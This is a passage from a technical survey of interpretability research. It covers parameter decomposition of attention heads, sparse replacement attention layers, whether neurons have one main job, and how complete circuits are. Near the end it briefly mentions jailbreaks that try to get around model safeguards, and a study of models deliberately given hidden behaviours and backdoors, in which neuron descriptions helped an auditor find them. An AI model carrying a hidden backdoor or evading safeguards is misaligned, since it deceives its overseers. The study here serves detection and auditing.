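Bushnaq and colleagues don't assume that a computation fits inside a head. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, splits a layer's weights into learned pieces that can extend across all its heads. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each *parameter subcomponent* $U_c V_c^{T}$ has rank one. It reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$, like a term in a singular value decomposition, but the directions of different subcomponents need not be perpendicular. There can also be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations that overlap.

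The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. Training keeps it small, and the method assumes that the model never needs it.

A second network then uses the model's activations to estimate which subcomponents the model needs on a particular input. It gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means researchers should be able to remove it, completely or partly, without changing the model's output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which uses an earlier form of the method, cautions that such ablations are not truly causal, because their effects depend on interactions within the model.

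To test these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value $m_c$ and runs the model with the altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{T} + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

It then measures the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. During training, some of the masks are random. An optimiser finds the others by searching the permitted range for the combination that changes the output most, and these adversarial ablations give the method its name.

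A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once can miss important ones whose effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so this test would class both as unimportant. An adversarial search would remove only one, changing the logit by 2, so the method would have to mark both as important.

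Testing every combination also rules out useless decompositions that act as lookup tables, with a separate subcomponent to reproduce the right output for each training text. Such a decomposition would seem perfect if only the subcomponent for the current text were on. But the masks can also turn unimportant subcomponents back on, and the thousands meant for other texts would then ruin the output.

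For the same reason, the method should be less prone to feature splitting than a sparse dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

Two penalties keep the explanation short. One favours using few subcomponents on each input, and the other favours subcomponents that the model needs rarely. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at $n$ tokens and 0 elsewhere, the second penalty is proportional to

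$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

The penalty is about 65 units for one subcomponent needed at 16 tokens, but about 51 in total for two subcomponents needed at 8 different tokens each. It therefore favours using separate subcomponents for jobs that occur on different inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues added it partly because some learned subcomponents had two unrelated uses, one for inputs with a strong positive dot product with the read direction and one for inputs with a strong negative dot product. This is similar to neurons that have different roles when their activations are positive and when they are negative.

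### One attention rule in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. A layer's query matrix is a stack of its heads' query matrices, and the same is true of its keys. Every subcomponent therefore has one read direction that all the heads share, and a write vector with a separate slice $U^h$ for each head $h$. Leaving out the remainders, the QK matrix of head $h$ is

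$$W_{QK}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h} \cdot U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,V_{K,c'}^{T}$$

Each term pairs a query subcomponent $c$ with a key subcomponent $c'$. Their two read directions specify a rule for which tokens should attend to which, and the number in brackets is the strength of that rule in head $h$. The model uses RoPE, so a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens goes between the two $U$ vectors. The same rule can therefore operate in several heads, with a different strength and range in each.

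Layer 1 used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, and none was confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this is only weak evidence that the computations are spread across heads.

A query subcomponent can span two heads even when each computation it serves takes place in only one. Suppose that one head attends from verbs to their subjects and another attends from verbs to their objects. Both need to detect verbs, so a single query subcomponent with slices in both heads could serve both. But if the key subcomponent for subjects has weight only in the first head, and the one for objects only in the second, each attention rule has zero strength in the other head. The training objective also has no term that favours keeping a subcomponent within one head.

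Better evidence has to come from the pairs and from what happens when researchers remove them.

### Previous-token behaviour beyond head L1H1

Head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1) gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the same layer also give that token a substantial share of theirs. By the usual standards, a researcher would still call L1H1 the model's previous-token head.

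Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. They matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, so they are active almost regardless of the text. The pair's strength is high for recent tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Both subcomponents have their largest weights in L1H1, but the same dependence on distance appears in other heads.

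Causal tests support this. Ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. On individual prompts, subtracting only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also removed the attention to recent tokens across heads. The second test is more specific because query subcomponent 316 also takes part in other pairs.

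The heads could all be fetching the same information from the previous token, which would make them redundant. To check, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which real inputs vary. They left out head L1H4, which has little to do with the previous token.

The subspaces that the heads read overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The subspaces they write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. So the heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but mostly read different information there. This may be because each head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, while five heads could together read up to 640. However, the differences from random matrices are very small, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the pattern only as a weak suggestion.

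L1H1 also has other functions. Query subcomponent 316 interacts with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to the boundaries between phrases and sentences. In L1H4 the attention reaches many tokens back, in L1H0 and L1H5 it reaches a few tokens back, and in L1H1 boundary tokens mainly attend to themselves. The label "previous-token head" is therefore wrong, because L1H1 does more than attend to the previous token and other heads also attend to the previous token.

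A third behaviour, detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there are", is much more concentrated, with almost all of it in L1H3 and a smaller part in L1H5. It combines query subcomponent 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", with two key subcomponents. Key subcomponent 218 responds to "it", and key subcomponent 485 responds most strongly to "there".

The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The detector also shows why researchers need to consider subcomponents in pairs. Query subcomponent 308 is strongly active at most linking verbs, but it usually matters only if a suitable "it" or "there" came before.

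### How far the decomposition can be trusted

The subcomponents leave a lot out, even in this small model. The model's prediction error was 2.71, and keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached that level after only 8–12% of its training computation. A long enough adversarial search can also find ways to severely damage the model's performance by ablating only subcomponents marked as unimportant.

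Researchers disagree about whether the method will work on larger models. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the decomposition is uninterpretable on larger models and that edits based on it work poorly. The competing method's developers have an interest in this conclusion, but the published attention results do come from only one four-layer model, mostly from one of its layers. These results show that heads can share an attention rule, but it is not known how common this is in models with billions of parameters.

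### Replacing a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, take the opposite approach to the same problem. They leave the original weights alone and train a new attention layer to imitate the old one. In *low-rank sparse attention*, each new head reads only one direction $v$ and writes only one direction $o$. Its activation at position $i$ is

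$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v \cdot x_j)$$

and it adds $z_i\,o$ to the layer's output. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Replacement heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active replacement heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK matrices in the replacement | 96 | 256 |

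The last row shows the main compromise. Ideally, each new head would have its own simple rule for where to attend. But performance fell sharply when He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower than in the original heads, so they kept the full width and had groups of new heads share a QK matrix. Each group is almost the same as an ordinary head whose outputs are sparse. The method therefore separates what heads copy much better than it separates where they attend.

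He et al. found versions of most of the well-known heads in Pythia-160M, including name movers, successor heads and copy suppression heads. Many of the new heads are narrower than the originals. One performs induction only for the word "you", another for last names and another for Italian text. In layer 6, separate units continue numbers and write abbreviations, two of the jobs that L12H0 combines in the larger Pythia-1.4B. Applying the method to L12H0's layer would show whether it can also separate the jobs of a single head.

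The "you" unit gets almost equal contributions from two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. To see how common this is, He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to supply 90% of each unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and the rest from more than three. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for units spread over several heads, only about a quarter.

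Some of the units in Llama-3.1-8B make sense only in combination. On the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Each unit has a clear trigger, but none identifies the number on its own. Even after heads are divided into simpler units, a single task may still be spread across several of them.

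Like the size of a sparse dictionary, the number of new heads is not evidence of superposition. Most of the new heads were inactive, and splitting induction by word could be a form of feature splitting. A language model's descriptions predicted the behaviour of the new heads about as well as that of sparse autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons, the new heads did better in six, worse in three, and showed no clear difference in the other 15.

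A control experiment tested whether the new layer learned a different organisation of attention. The layer left 11.3% of the variation in the original outputs unexplained when its QK matrices were trained freely, and 12.4% when they were fixed to those of the original heads. He and colleagues conclude that the trained matrices capture something that the originals do not. But the gap is only about one percentage point, so the original attention patterns are enough for most of what the new layer does.

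Parameter subcomponents are parts of the model's own weights, and together with the remainder they add up to the original matrix, whereas a replacement layer may produce similar outputs by different means. Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar layer with many heads and found some heads that seemed to perform induction, but they couldn't solve the problems they had training it.

### Roles for units that span heads

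The previous-token pair is an incomplete role under the four-part definition, and it supplies half of the role of each of several heads. It has a trigger, since it makes tokens attend to recent positions, but it has no single write, because what each head copies depends on that head's OV matrix.

For the pairs that detect "it is" and "there are", four value subcomponents tend to matter whenever either of the two key subcomponents does. The researchers can therefore begin to describe what the rule copies as well as where it attends. They have not yet studied how later layers use the result.

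A low-rank sparse attention head has both a trigger and a fixed write, so it fits the definition more easily. However, its description is of the replacement layer, and applies to the original model only if the original heads together behave the same way. Researchers could test this by removing the matching contribution from each original head and checking whether the effect matches the unit's description.

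Heads still matter when a unit spans several of them, because each head has its own softmax, and the unit's effect in a head depends on that head's other scores. Suppose that a shared rule adds 2 to the score of the previous token in two heads, and each head chooses among ten tokens. In the first head, all the other scores are 0, so the previous token gets 45% of the attention. In the second head, another rule gives a comma a score of 4 and the remaining scores are 0, so the previous token gets only 11%.

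Finding a single role is less informative for learned units than for ordinary attention heads. A language model's training objective does not explicitly reward heads for having one role, but researchers train subcomponents and sparse heads so that few are needed on each input, which makes them more likely to fit short descriptions. The effect of ablating query subcomponent 316 is stronger evidence than its label, because the training objective has no term for attention to recent tokens and does not require several heads to lose it together.

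## Whether most neurons have one main job

If most neurons fit a short description, even though they aren't trained to, researchers could explain MLP layers directly, without first learning a dictionary or a decomposition. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that they can. Two more studies supported the idea in November, one from Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and one from Anthropic. The three studies count jobs differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

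### The estimate for Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related ones, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%, which matters for whether a circuit built from neurons can be complete.

This tally counts poles, and each neuron has two. If a neuron responds to legal terms when its activation is positive and to recipes when it is negative, the tally counts two poles with one job each, although most people would say that the neuron has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one job, and whether one pole does is independent of the other, both poles will have one job in 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons will have a different job for each sign. The gap between the share of poles with one job and the share of neurons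 with one job may be smaller in practice, because one pole of a neuron can be almost inactive. In the neuron that adds "John", for example, the gate is open only when the activation is negative.

According to Cammarata, the estimate also depends on how weak an activation researchers count and whether they treat closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. This standard is easier to meet than having one job, since a neuron with three related jobs would pass. Cammarata offers the numbers as a rough guide, and restored them to the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without them.

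The contrast with earlier results is still very large. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's automated project found 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the same year. But the models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since then, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise from 1.7% to 90%.

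### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases where a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. The neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is an example. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a news report in Chinese, gives a visual example. A neuron might start with rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things and to round objects, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would probably think the combination was arbitrary.

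Under superposition, the combination of things a neuron responds to would be arbitrary, because the network could have grouped unrelated things in many other ways that worked almost as well. Knowing what else the neuron responds to would then reveal very little. Under recursive generalization, researchers can trace how the grouping developed.

A chain of associations found afterwards is weak evidence that a neuron began with one concept and spread to related ones, because a few plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts. Copies of the model saved during training allow a better test. For example, if a neuron is supposed to have spread from "diy" to "do it yourself", but it responded to "do it yourself" first, the proposed history is wrong. Cammarata has watched neurons develop over training and reports the expected pattern everywhere so far, including in the least legible neurons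 of a retrained InceptionV1, which were extending to related concepts. Those neurons are a harder test than ones that already look tidy.

Recursive generalization, if it is the right explanation, mainly makes it easier to work out why a neuron has several triggers. It does not reduce the number of jobs the neuron has. A short description that covered both rapeseed and broccoli would be too vague to predict much else. Switching off the neuron's response to broccoli would also disturb its response to flowers, however the two came to share a neuron.

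### A retrained vision model

Much of the case against superposition comes from image models. Researchers first studying InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The "99%" in the headline of 高's report refers to results of this kind in vision models, not language models.

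Cammarata then trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small versions should instead have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

Cammarata ran a more extreme version of this experiment on layer 3b of InceptionV1, cutting the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so later layers cannot get the same information by another route. All ten neurons were readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

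This result seems to conflict with the hypothesis that networks represent unrelated features in the same neurons whenever they have more features than neurons. However, the toy models of superposition did this only when features were sparse, so the experiment counts against the hypothesis only if the features that layer 3b represents are sparse enough. It would also help to know whether later layers can still distinguish the ten angles. If so, combinations of the ten neurons must preserve that information. Otherwise, the network has discarded it, and each neuron appears to have one job partly because the layer represents less information.

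Cammarata also has new explanations for the two best-known examples from *Zoom In*. According to Cammarata, the neuron that seemed to detect cats and cars really detects V shapes. The older method generated an image that excited the neuron as much as possible, which tended to add whiskers and fur because cats and dogs are so common in the training data. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and studied both of its poles. The positive pole responds to a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the V-shaped spray from a fireboat and the front of a car, while the negative pole responds to round faces, balls and wheels.

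The flames and the spray are the most persuasive cases because they have nothing to do with cats or cars. But the new description also has to explain the cat legs that *Zoom In* reported, and a loose enough definition of a V could fit many pictures. Researchers could test the description with plain drawings of V shapes, and with cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the shape.

The other example was a car signal that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. After tracing gradients through this circuit and ablating parts of it, Cammarata's team concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car signal passes through them to later circuits for both cars and dogs. On this account, the neurons have one job that is useful for both.

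*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) took the opposite approach to the same network, starting from the hypothesis that superposition causes the polysemantic neurons and applying sparse autoencoders to the early layers. 高 reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features to respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. If this holds generally, sparse autoencoders can make a network look less selective than it is. But how broadly a feature responds depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so a comparison with one dictionary cannot settle whether neurons are better units in general.

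If nearly all neurons turn out to have one job, superposition among them must be rare, because superposition would make them polysemantic. But finding many polysemantic neurons would not establish superposition, because recursive generalization also produces them.

Linsefors gives theoretical reasons to expect little superposition among neurons. If a network used superposition everywhere, interference would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. As empirical evidence, Linsefors notes that the parameter decomposition described in the previous section found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. However, this evidence is weakened because those subcomponents did not reproduce the model's full performance and could have missed some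 of its computations.

### Counting roles from circuits

Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its MLP layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token.

To test whether weak activations matter, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations in each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The neurons that matter change from token to token, so this result does not show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. On average, a neuron is among the strongest 7.8% on about one in thirteen of the tokens its expert processes. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect on later components when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

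They then looked for roles in these strong activations. For each neuron, they traced the small circuits it takes part in and clustered those circuits into groups called *modes*, each with its own function.

Most neurons had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the others. The rest had a few modes. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, which is a weaker claim than that every neuron has a single function.

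This method captures more of a neuron's role than a list of activating texts does, because it includes both what triggers the neuron and how its output is used. It still needs a rule for when two circuits are similar enough to share a mode, so the problem of how finely to divide roles remains. The result doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two studies used different models, one counted neurons while the other counted poles, and a "majority" could be much less than 90%.

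### How well descriptions predict a neuron

Agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then put the descriptions through several tests. In one, another model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. The description "cooking" will separate recipes from random passages very well, even if the neuron responds only to baking. The problem is worse when the neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it does so in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also 495 of the others, so only 16% of its picks will be right. Near misses, such as recipes without baking, would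 test the description better.

In a more demanding test, the judge simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and measured how much of the damage the simulated values could repair. In the high-activation range, the simulated values repaired 73% of the restorable damage. If only half of the total damage were restorable, that would be about 37% of the total. Still, unlike the judge's success at recognising texts, this test shows that the descriptions capture something that the model uses.

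The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what a neuron responds to most strongly, but little evidence about any other roles, because an agent writing from a description has no reason to include what the description leaves out.

*NeuronScope* holds that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, but it also attributes earlier methods' poor descriptions partly to writing each one in a single attempt. Its agents revise their descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. Better descriptions are therefore compatible with neurons having either one main job or several.

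The procedure itself can also produce a good score. Sparse autoencoders gave readable features even for networks with random weights, so researchers need to know how the same analysis treats directions with no expected role in the model. A random direction in a layer's activations mixes many neurons. If such directions also had a few clear modes, finding clear modes in neurons would not be a reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis, but their headline figures, 95% measured against random text and 73% against a ceiling, do not measure how much better neurons are than random directions.

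### One output at a time

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream by interpreting their output vectors. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The measure counts a neuron as mixing concepts only if it contributes them at the same time. The John neuron adds one concept in both of its known contexts, so it doesn't count, even if its triggers are unrelated. A neuron could also use its two poles for unrelated purposes and not count, if it never contributed both concepts together. The finding is therefore strong evidence that neurons' outputs are usually coherent, but it leaves open how many kinds of input activate them. The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, which may differ from the share of neurons that ever mix concepts.

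Shone and Dunlap revisited two other objections to studying neurons. The first was that the meaning of a direction might change from layer to layer, which would make neurons hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it.

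*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their outputs, used as steering vectors, worked about as well as trained methods. A neuron that passes both tests may still have other jobs that the tests never trigger.

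### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers who built circuits from autoencoder features often did so because neuron circuits seemed to need too many parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had largely used the wrong vectors. These comparisons treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron, but the layer's output matrix has already mixed the neurons by then.

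Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to agree with "managers". They found each circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by a gradient. This score estimates how much the change affects the choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set each of the others to its average activation.

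Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two verb forms when only circuit $C$ is intact. $M$ is the whole model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated, and $\bar C$ is everything outside the circuit. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it should support the right answer. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, the circuit scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.05 for completeness.

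Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. This greatly reduced the gap with autoencoder features, and a better way of calculating the gradients, called RelP, closed it. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed while it works backwards from the answer. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Results on two Gemma 2 models also supported these findings.

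The comparison gave the autoencoders some advantage, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a single unit, even though it has no label and may contain many different things. Circuits built from neurons have no such error, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

Finding a small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has only one job. A neuron that helps with plural subjects in one text might do something unrelated in another. Arora and colleagues have better evidence about roles from questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, they found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. This supports a role for each group on these questions, but does not show that each neuron has a single role across all text.

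### Larger models use more neurons per token

The 92.2% result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

In all four families of dense models, which compute every neuron for every token, the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

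| Family | Model sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models are therefore proportionally sparser, but an explanation of a single token has to cover more neurons. This does not contradict Cammarata's claim that each neuron has one main job, though it limits what follows from that claim. Even if the descriptions of all 286,000 neurons were right, a researcher would still need some way to summarise them.

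The difference between 286,000 neurons and the 200 in the verb circuit comes mostly from what the two studies measured. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve one difference between two verb forms, and they held the neurons outside their circuit at their average activations. inneratom-ai needed to preserve predictions over the whole vocabulary, and set the other neurons to zero. A behaviour can have a small circuit even when the full prediction depends on very many neurons.

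inneratom-ai also questioned how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. They left the *shared expert* untouched, a part of each layer that processes every token. If researchers count its neurons too, the rule keeps about 18% of the active ones. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. The original result is correct for the neurons it covered, but 7.8% understates how much of the model is in use.

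Routing can also make expert neurons look more selective. If a router sends mostly cooking terms to one expert, even a fairly unselective neuron there will seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the incoming token, so the effect may be smaller.

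Cammarata, answering questions on social media, said that better models tend to be easier to interpret and that the approach should carry over to new architectures. 高 reports that the evidence for this came from older and newer convolutional networks and from transformers. The 23-model study measured how many neurons a model needs, not how readable each one is, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's remark. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

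### Weak activations

The claim that neurons have few roles depends on excluding weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges that including them makes neurons look broader, but finds that the weak activations are mostly for related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata also opposes using one cut-off for all neurons, since each has its own natural range.

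The ablation result gives some reason to ignore weak activations, though many tiny activations could matter together. Tigges and colleagues' rule removes 3,776 activations from each layer's chosen experts. If each contributed a vector of length $\varepsilon$, their sum would have length $3{,}776\,\varepsilon$ if they all pointed the same way, but only about $61\,\varepsilon$ if they pointed in random directions. The small rise in loss after removing them suggests that their combined effect rarely matters much to the model's predictions.

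However, that rise is an average, so a rare ability could depend heavily on weak activations without much effect on the overall figure. If all of the rise fell on 1% of tokens, and those tokens started with an average loss, their loss would nearly quadruple.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a more direct reason for caution. Across several language models, it found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic. Different concepts tended to activate a given neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. For example, if a neuron's activation were usually near 10 for French text and near 4 for legal text, a researcher who looked only at activations above 7 would call it a French neuron and miss its legal role.

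The two results can both be true. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found a pattern in when neurons activate, while Tigges and colleagues measured whether removing activations harms the model. The activation near 4 might carry information about legal text that the model hardly uses. Ablating only this range, and only on legal text, would show whether it has its own role.

A neuron might also affect later layers differently depending on how strongly it activates. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. A neuron always adds a multiple of one vector, so in principle it could also have several uses, even if its output seems to represent one concept. But Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary neurons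 do.

### The choice of texts

These counts all depend on the texts researchers used. For that reason, testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from, and suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

The objection comes with a list of harder texts:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
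- random words strung together
- rare tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later stages of training
- malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards

Studying neurons only on ordinary text could make them look simpler than they are. If a neuron has a second role that appears only in jailbreaks, a sample of ordinary documents may contain no examples of it. The neuron would then appear to have one job, and its description would fail on jailbreaks, where a safety researcher needs it. The agents' success at writing strongly activating passages does not rule out a second role, because they based the passages on the known one.

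Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from earlier training, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This suggests that neuron descriptions can stay useful after a model's behaviour changes, though the study doesn't test most of the texts on the list.

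## Whether a circuit with unassigned parts can be complete

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly and still contain parts that nobody can describe. Cammarata's preliminary audits left 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B without an explanation, so a large circuit made of those neurons will almost certainly include some unexplained poles. Such a circuit is complete in the *behavioural* sense if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. It is not complete in the *explanatory* sense, which also requires that researchers can describe what each part contributes.

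### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues defined behavioural completeness because measuring faithfulness can't reveal that a circuit is missing redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness, although the explanation leaves out half of what the model uses. Removing $C_1$ reveals the omission, because the researcher's circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model still succeeds by using $C_2$.

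Their criterion extends this idea to every part of a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, and let $M$ be the whole model. The circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. In other words, the circuit and the model have to go on performing alike whenever both lose the same parts.

If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness gap, $|F(C) - F(M)|$. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it becomes $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, which measures how well the rest of the model does without the circuit. Some later studies, including Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits, report only a scaled version of this quantity and call it completeness.

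A circuit can pass at both extremes and still be incomplete. Suppose a model needs $b$ and either $a$ or $c$, and the proposed circuit is $\{a, b\}$. The circuit works by itself, and the model fails without it because $c$ is useless without $b$, so both scores are perfect. But removing only $a$ from both makes the circuit fail, while the model still works using $b$ and $c$. The circuit is missing the backup $c$, which only an intermediate choice of $K$ reveals.

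Checking every choice of $K$ is rarely possible. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on a sample of sentences. A circuit of 79 heads has about $6 \times 10^{23}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore drew some subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built up $K$ piece by piece to make the difference as large as possible.

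The random subsets and the whole classes gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, using sets that included heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning. The results from random subsets are weak evidence because only ten were tested. If one subset in a thousand exposed a serious gap, ten random draws would find one about 1% of the time. A greedy search is better at finding gaps, but it can't prove that there are none.

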